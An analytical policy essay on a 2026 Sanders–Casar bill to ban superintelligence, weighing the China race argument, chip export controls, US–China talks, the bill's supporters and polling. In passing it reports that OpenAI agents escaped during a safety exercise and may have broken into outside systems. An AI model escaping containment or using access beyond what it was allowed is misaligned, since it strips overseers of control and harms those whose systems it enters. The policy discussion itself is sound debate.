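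Sanders and Casar follow much the same order, with a national law first and an international agreement afterwards. Two of their precursor characteristics resemble ControlAI's early bans. Scher and colleagues instead put the two strongest countries under the same rules at the same time. Miotti (2026) repeated his demand in TIME on the day the sponsors published the bill text. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

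### What the bill contains and what it lacks

| Element | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Until development can proceed safely | Permanent |
| Limit on new training | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations, during the pause only |
| Limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 operations | None reported |
| Chip tracking | Every cluster above 16 H100s, and new chips from the factory onwards | None reported |
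| Research | Ban on methods that make AI more capable or cheaper to train | No general ban, but models that can automate AI research are illegal |
| Foreign inspections | Yes | Left to later agreements |
| Countries outside the agreement | Export controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Export controls |
| Punishment of individuals | Left mainly to each country | Up to 20 years in prison |

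The bill is stronger on punishment because it can send people to prison, which no international technical body could do. Its largest gap is that it does not require chip tracking. Congress could add this requirement without any foreign country's consent, by making American data centres report their chips and what they use them for. These reports would help the department enforce the pause at home and give American negotiators evidence to show a Chinese counterpart who doubted that the United States had stopped.

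The bill's limit on training also ends once the department writes its rules. If the agreement then took another five years, the United States would be asking China to accept limits that the US itself might no longer have.

### Would a US halt hand China the lead?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours technological growth, attacked the bill on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" and leave the underlying risks in place. Some Democrats agree. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the idea of a data centre moratorium "idiocy" in March, arguing that China would move faster. Marcus, who is much more worried about AI than Castro is, makes a similar objection to the permanent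 ban.

Supporters of a halt answer that the United States can risk moving first because it is ahead in AI and controls much of the chip supply. They add that nobody will take an American demand for a ban seriously while American companies are racing to build superintelligence. Trump agreed with part of the first point in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, when he said, according to Roll Call, that the United States leads China "by a lot". But he meant this as a reason to keep racing, and he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

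The US leads China in AI, but the lead looks short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate compares released models on public tests, so it may miss stronger models that companies in either country have not released. It also predates the models of late 2026.

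If the American lead is seven months and American developers stop completely, Chinese developers will catch up in seven months at their present speed, or in 14 months at half that speed. A four-year pause is possible given how slowly federal agencies write rules, and the lead would last that long only if Chinese progress fell to about a seventh of its present speed. The lead is therefore enough to justify a pause of several months without waiting for China, but a pause of several years would also need something that slows Chinese developers down.

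Chinese progress might slow if American progress stopped. Developers in both countries read each other's papers, and OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. A laboratory that learns from a stronger model has less to learn once that model stops improving. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it would shrink as the gap closed. American companies could also keep doing research during the pause, so they might regain some lost ground quickly when it ended, but under the permanent ban they could not try to catch up with a Chinese superintelligence.

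### Chips

Export controls are the strongest part of the supporters' case. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands have limited sales of the machines that make such chips. China has money and skilled engineers but still struggles to produce leading chips in large numbers.

Some chips get past the controls, however. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the rate assumed earlier, 140,000 chips in one cluster would reach the bill's threshold in about two days. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so any one laboratory would need longer. But smuggling on that scale could easily supply a training run larger than the pause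 would allow in the United States.

Trump has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with the argument that the United States should not pause because it might lose to China. It also weakens the supporters' case, because their plan depends on controls that an unsympathetic president can relax.

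### What winning would mean

The two sides also disagree about what happens to the country that builds superintelligence first. When Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he assumes that it would serve the country that built it. If nobody can control it, China would gain nothing by building it first, and it would be just as bad for Americans if the US did. Castro considers many of the worst risks speculative, so for him the lead is worth having. Sanders thinks the companies are already losing control, so for him a lead mostly means reaching disaster sooner.

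Castro's point about the underlying risks holds even if Sanders is right about the danger, since an uncontrolled Chinese system would threaten Americans too. An American ban would still delay such a system for some time, because the most advanced developers would have stopped and those behind them would need to catch up. Whether the delay justified the ban's drawbacks would depend on how governments used it.

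It is also unclear how hard China is trying to build superintelligence in particular. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for it, and DeepSeek's founder has long said his goal is AGI. But the government's main AI programme from that year focuses on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. A country that mostly wants useful products might give up superintelligence fairly readily, but it would be much less willing to accept a low limit on all training.

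### Reagan and Gorbachev

Sanders compares the talks he wants with those between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated over nuclear weapons while their countries were enemies. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is an encouraging precedent because the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, although neither trusted the other.

But Reagan had not stopped first. The United States began putting new missiles in Western Europe in 1983 and then traded them away. Gorbachev did try stopping first, suspending Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and inviting the Americans to join him. They kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. Opponents of the bill predict a similar outcome for an American pause.

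Richard Nixon set a better precedent for moving first when he renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Most of the world agreed to a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. An American ban on superintelligence could similarly help start negotiations, but the Soviet programme is a strong reason to insist on the kind of verification that Scher and colleagues describe.

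### The Trump–Xi talks

Sanders had been pressing for talks with China for months before the bill. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol for a panel. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with the threats from AI, according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft. In May, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* made three requests of Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Sanders called for scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous behaviour, for both governments to ensure that models are safe, and for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

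He defined it there as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". The bill's first test has no such condition, so his proposed treaty might have covered fewer systems than his proposed law.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, the day after the sponsors published the bill's text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Neither government explained which incidents would count or what it would have to disclose. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese company.

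Trump and Xi did not agree to any limits on AI at their summit. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Xi's phrase is closer to Sanders's language than Trump's is, but it does not commit China to any limit. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult subjects left unresolved.

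The US and China did not clearly agree on what to call the subject. The White House says they agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. But the Chinese State Council's account uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both accounts. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reports that the State Department has ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use Trump's term in all communications. Sanders and Casar would have that department negotiate a ban on superintelligence, which in its new vocabulary could mean a ban on all AI.

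Contacts have continued since the summit. In October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the technology called for cooperation between governments and that a task force under Jay Clayton was considering safeguards and possible regulation, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue with China in November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. The two governments could build on these contacts if they ever wanted a ban, though none of this amounts to negotiating one.

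### What evidence would settle the dispute

Better measurement of the gap between the leading American and Chinese models would help most with the argument about the pause. A tester independent of both governments could give these models the same unpublished tasks every few months. A fairly long American pause would be much safer if the gap grew to two years, but Castro's warning would be very hard to rebut if the gap were two months.

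How fast China could catch up depends on its chips and on how much its developers learn from American models. Officials could compare China's known chip imports and production with the number of chips its data centres seem to be running. If American companies made their models harder to copy and Chinese progress then slowed sharply, that would support the idea that a US pause would slow both countries. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, supporters of a pause would have to rely almost entirely on export controls to slow China.

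China's willingness to accept limits is easier to test than either side usually admits. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reports. Each country could start by declaring one data centre and letting the other's inspectors check how its chips were used. A refusal by China would suggest that it was unwilling to accept limits, though the United States might refuse first. Congress could also write a time limit into the bill, so that the pause began at once but continued past a year only if China had accepted verified limits. Opponents would still dislike the first year, but the United States would no longer be committing to an indefinite pause regardless of what China did.

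A trial inspection cannot show whether people could control a superintelligence. Researchers can study how well their methods work on weaker systems, and repeated failures would make winning the race to superintelligence look less valuable. Success would be harder to interpret, because a method that controls a weaker model might fail on one that understands the method better than the researchers who designed it.

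## Who supports the bill, and how does that compare with the earlier calls?

The bill's known supporters are a much narrower group than the signatories of the 2025 statement. Coverage up to early December names only Sanders and Casar as sponsors, and no Republican in Congress appears to have joined them. A few employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but several people and groups who fear superintelligence want milder measures.

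### The bill's endorsers

Sanders and Casar named no outside supporters in their 3 September press release. When they published the text three weeks later, they gave the Associated Press a statement showing support from a number of experts and current AI company employees. Cappelletti quotes two of the employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, favours a ban for the foreseeable future and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

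Cerón Uribe describes a gamble that might turn out well, while Scholz expects to lose. Both reasons would weaken if researchers learned to control superintelligence, so they are better arguments for a ban now than for a permanent one. Two employees are also a very small sample, though it takes some courage to publicly support a law that could close your employer. The 1,200 who asked in July for help with a slowdown made a milder request, and it is unclear how many of them would want prison terms for building a banned system.

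Some reports have wrongly listed signatories of the 2025 statement as backers of the bill. The mistake apparently comes from older coverage such as Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), which named Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They signed the statement eleven months before the bill existed. Any of them may now support the bill, but signing the statement is not evidence of that, because the statement allows for lifting the prohibition and the bill does not.

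The Future of Life Institute, which organised both appeals, is not among the endorsers named in news reports either. It did sign the September letter to Senate leaders from ARI and its partners, who called their requests the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. The coalition wrote 13 days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, but did not ask the Senate to take it up. An organisation could still want both that minimum and a ban.

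### Has any Republican joined?

Among well-known figures on the right, Bannon has come closest to supporting the bill, though he holds no office. He and Sanders both attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington on 15 September. According to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026), they agreed that AI is dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington is moving too slowly. Bannon could hold both views without supporting a new federal department or a charter system, which many conservatives would dislike even if they feared superintelligence.

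Republicans in Congress who worry about AI have supported other bills. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill on the day of the conference. Celeste Maloy of Utah helped draft the SAFE AI Act, and Mike Lawler of New York cosponsored the voluntary guidelines for AI agents. Some Republicans will evidently work with Democrats on AI safety, so party loyalty alone does not explain why none has joined Sanders.

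Few Democrats seem to have joined him either. Common Dreams reports that in August Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and that he later complained that the companies had not answered most of his questions. Coverage does not name any of those lawmakers as a cosponsor of the ban. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was serving in the House when he signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But he is another of the drafters of the SAFE AI Act, which proposes a regulator rather than a ban.

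Organisations from the left and the right have worked together more easily on general principles. The groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March document about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. The Institute for Family Studies also signed the September letter to the Senate.

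| Text | Main demand | Supporters on the right | Supporters inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Bannon, Beck and others | Some researchers, as individuals |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Humans stay in charge of AI | Institute for Family Studies and others | Organisations are the main signatories shown |
| Letter of 16 September | Binding standards and independent evaluations | Institute for Family Studies | None, since organisations signed |
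| The bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause | None named | Cerón Uribe, Scholz and others not named |

A coalition usually shrinks when a slogan becomes a bill, because supporters have to agree with more than the aim. Supporting this bill also means accepting its definitions, penalties and department, and the politicians who proposed it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that signatories of the 2025 statement included five Nobel laureates, former national security officials and the businessman Richard Branson. Many of them could reasonably support that statement but oppose the bill.

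### Supporters of the goal who want another bill

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Roll Call noted that he stopped short of endorsing the ban.

Steinhauser did not explain in that statement what a measured approach would include. The day before the sponsors announced their bill, he published an article urging Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end "reckless competition" over AI. His group also signed the September letter. He therefore seems to want mandatory rules at home and a verified agreement with China, possibly before the United States stops anything on its own. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, American developers would stop first and diplomacy would follow.

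Gary Marcus objects instead to making the ban permanent, though he could accept a long pause. If the sponsors added a condition for lifting the ban, they might win him over but not Steinhauser. If they made the pause depend on Chinese participation, they might win over Steinhauser but not Marcus, and could lose supporters who want an immediate halt. The sponsors' choice depends partly on whether they need votes soon or want to establish a position for later.

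A few critics on the left doubt that superintelligence should be the priority. According to Axios, they see talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of advertising for the industry and would focus on harms that people already experience. Sanders spent years working on those harms, and his data centre bill still covers many of them.

By 1 December, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had proposed rival legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Safety experts warned that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei's proposal lets wavering members of Congress act against the danger without accepting the ban. It also makes it harder for opponents to argue that slowing down is a fringe idea.

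### What the country would give up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation opposes the bill mostly because of the benefits that would be lost. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues in the group's statement that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He finds a ban especially odd when politicians talk so much about affordability. He thinks people already enjoy these benefits, while many of the worst dangers are predictions. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue as developers build stronger systems.

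Castro was responding to the September 3 summary, which included no compute threshold. He called the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances", a fair description of a ban on anything that could match people across a broad range of tasks. It describes the later text less accurately, though the ban on precursor characteristics could still remove many current products.

Casar's reply that the bill would not pause all AI is largely right for specialised tools. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3×10^21 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.07×10^24 operations for the largest version of its protein model ESM3, about a ninth of the threshold. Researchers could keep building models like these during the pause, as long as the models did not help anyone design biological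 weapons.

But his reply does not cover the general-purpose models that scientists use to write code, analyse data and suggest experiments. The pause would stop developers from training stronger ones, which would probably delay some treatments. Sanders and Casar have not published an estimate of that loss, and ITIF's statement does not include one.

The disagreement is over whether a delay would lower the chance of human extinction enough to outweigh the lives that stronger AI could have saved in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that stronger AI would save 100,000 lives a year worldwide. A two-year pause would then mean 200,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000. A ban that gave up the same benefit for 100 years would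 mean 10 million such deaths and would need to lower the chance by more than one in 800.

Someone who takes Hinton's odds of 10 to 20 percent seriously would find either reduction small. Castro could answer that nobody can measure such odds or detect a reduction of one in 40,000, so the calculation would justify stopping almost any technology that somebody feared. He could add that an American ban might not lower the risk at all if other countries continued. Both objections are serious, but the future medical benefits on his side of the calculation are predictions too, and the example gives the bill no credit for preventing disasters short of extinction.

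His preference for doing safety work alongside development is harder to defend after the summer of 2026. The companies already had safety teams, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise. Sam Altman said around the beginning of September that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". That supports a slowdown but does not show that it should be indefinite. Casar's preferred comparison, that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", is a good argument for inspections but not for a permanent ban, because cities inspect food trucks so that they can stay open.

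### What the polls measured

The poll most often cited for a ban is older than the bill. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and released the results with its statement. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The questions used the term "superhuman AI", and the 64 percent includes people who thought nobody should ever develop it.

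Random sampling error for a poll of that size is about plus or minus two percentage points, too small to explain the majority. The wording is a bigger worry, because most people have had little reason to think about superintelligence and few would reject the condition "until it is safe" for any product. An advocacy group also wrote the questions, which did not cover prison, the closure of companies, a lead for China or slower medical research. Opponents would raise all of these early in a debate.

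Max Tegmark overstated the third finding when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, but the other 95 percent included people who were unsure and people who wanted AI to keep advancing under rules. The first two findings, 64 and 73 percent, add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of the sample must have wanted both regulation and a delay. The results are therefore compatible with having both a ban and a regulator.

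Polls on the pause proposed in the 2023 letter show how much wording can matter. That year, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. The polling company YouGov had asked different questions and found between 58 and 61 percent in favour. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain some of the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents either way, but the size of the majority would matter to a politician deciding how to vote.

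Coverage of the bill up to early December cites no 2026 poll on a permanent ban. The Associated Press instead reported its own survey with NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. The survey is better evidence of support for Sanders's data centre bill than for this one, because someone can worry about AI's use of water and electricity without having an opinion on superintelligence.

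### Is this the "strong public buy-in" of the 2025 statement?

The 2025 signatories made public buy-in a condition for lifting the prohibition. In the institute's poll, 64 percent said that superintelligence should wait, but this does not show whether they would eventually accept it. Someone in that majority might welcome superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe, or might still refuse it. The poll does suggest that the public had not given its consent by October 2025.

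Journalists also disagreed on what consent would mean. Reuters described a ban until "the public demands it", while Transformer described one until the public backs it. Demand is a much stronger condition than backing. People may accept a new airport near their city without demanding one, so a government that waited for demand might never build it.

A useful poll would ask two questions. The first would describe the bill, including its penalties and the main objections, and ask whether Congress should pass it. A large majority in favor would show support for imposing a ban. The second would ask whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence if most scientists considered it safe and controllable. Only the second question bears on the condition for lifting a ban, and a single survey would still be a poor basis for lifting one, since opinions could change quickly after an accident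 or a medical breakthrough.

Public support can also be broad without deciding many votes. In the early 1980s roughly 70 percent of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but Ronald Reagan opposed it and still won 49 states in 1984, because people had other reasons to choose him. For the bill's sponsors, the number of voters who would abandon a candidate over superintelligence may matter more than overall support, but none of these polls measured it.

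### Prospects after the midterms

The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats will control the next Congress and choose its committee chairs, so a reintroduced bill has a better chance of a hearing. Sanders is the ranking minority member of the Senate committee for health, education, labor and pensions and could well become its chairman. He could then question AI executives about jobs and health, but a ban on superintelligence would probably go to the Commerce Committee, as his data centre bill did.

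Even with a majority, Democrats and their allies will almost certainly need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They held 47 seats before the election and would have had to win 13 of the 22 seats that Republicans were defending to reach 60. They would need even more Republican votes to override a veto from Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029. There is no sign that he would sign the bill, and Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump has "very little understanding of what this issue is about".

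The sponsors would also have to persuade their own side. By early December, Hashim and colleagues were calling the rival frontier AI bills the strongest yet, and Democratic leaders could pass one of those through the House and say they had acted. Congress is therefore very unlikely to enact the full ban before 2029. Casar's narrower bill on self-improving AI has a better chance, especially if there is another serious accident. Congress could also add small pieces, such as a duty to seek an agreement with China, to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto.

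### What an unpassed bill can do

Support for an earlier Sanders proposal grew over several years. His 2013 bill for a national health insurance system had no Senate cosponsors. When he introduced Medicare for All in 2017, after his first presidential campaign, 16 senators cosponsored it. Congress never passed the bill, but it changed what Democratic candidates had to talk about. Four of the cosponsors, Elizabeth Warren, Kamala Harris, Cory Booker and Kirsten Gillibrand, then ran for president and had to defend or qualify their support throughout the 2020 campaign.

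Progressives seem to have a similar plan for superintelligence. Wu reports that they want the ban to be a top priority for potential presidential candidates, and Sanders said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Two possible contenders for 2028 had already responded to the wider issue. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies. As the Associated Press described them, neither proposal was a ban. A candidate can now present such a plan as the moderate option, which was harder when nobody prominent was proposing anything stronger.

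None of the three rival bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues see as a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Sanders and Casar's ban may have contributed to that shift, but the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings could have produced it without the ban. Better evidence of the ban's influence would be a sponsor saying it had influenced a bill, or a later draft that reused its wording.

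The bill could also weaken Republican support for a ban. Concern about superintelligence still crosses party lines, but Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left. Some Republicans who might have supported the 2025 statement's version could oppose a ban if they come to see it as his project. Casar seems aware of this risk, since he hopes his narrower bill will attract Republicans. A Republican cosponsor for either bill in 2027 would suggest that the sponsors had avoided the problem.
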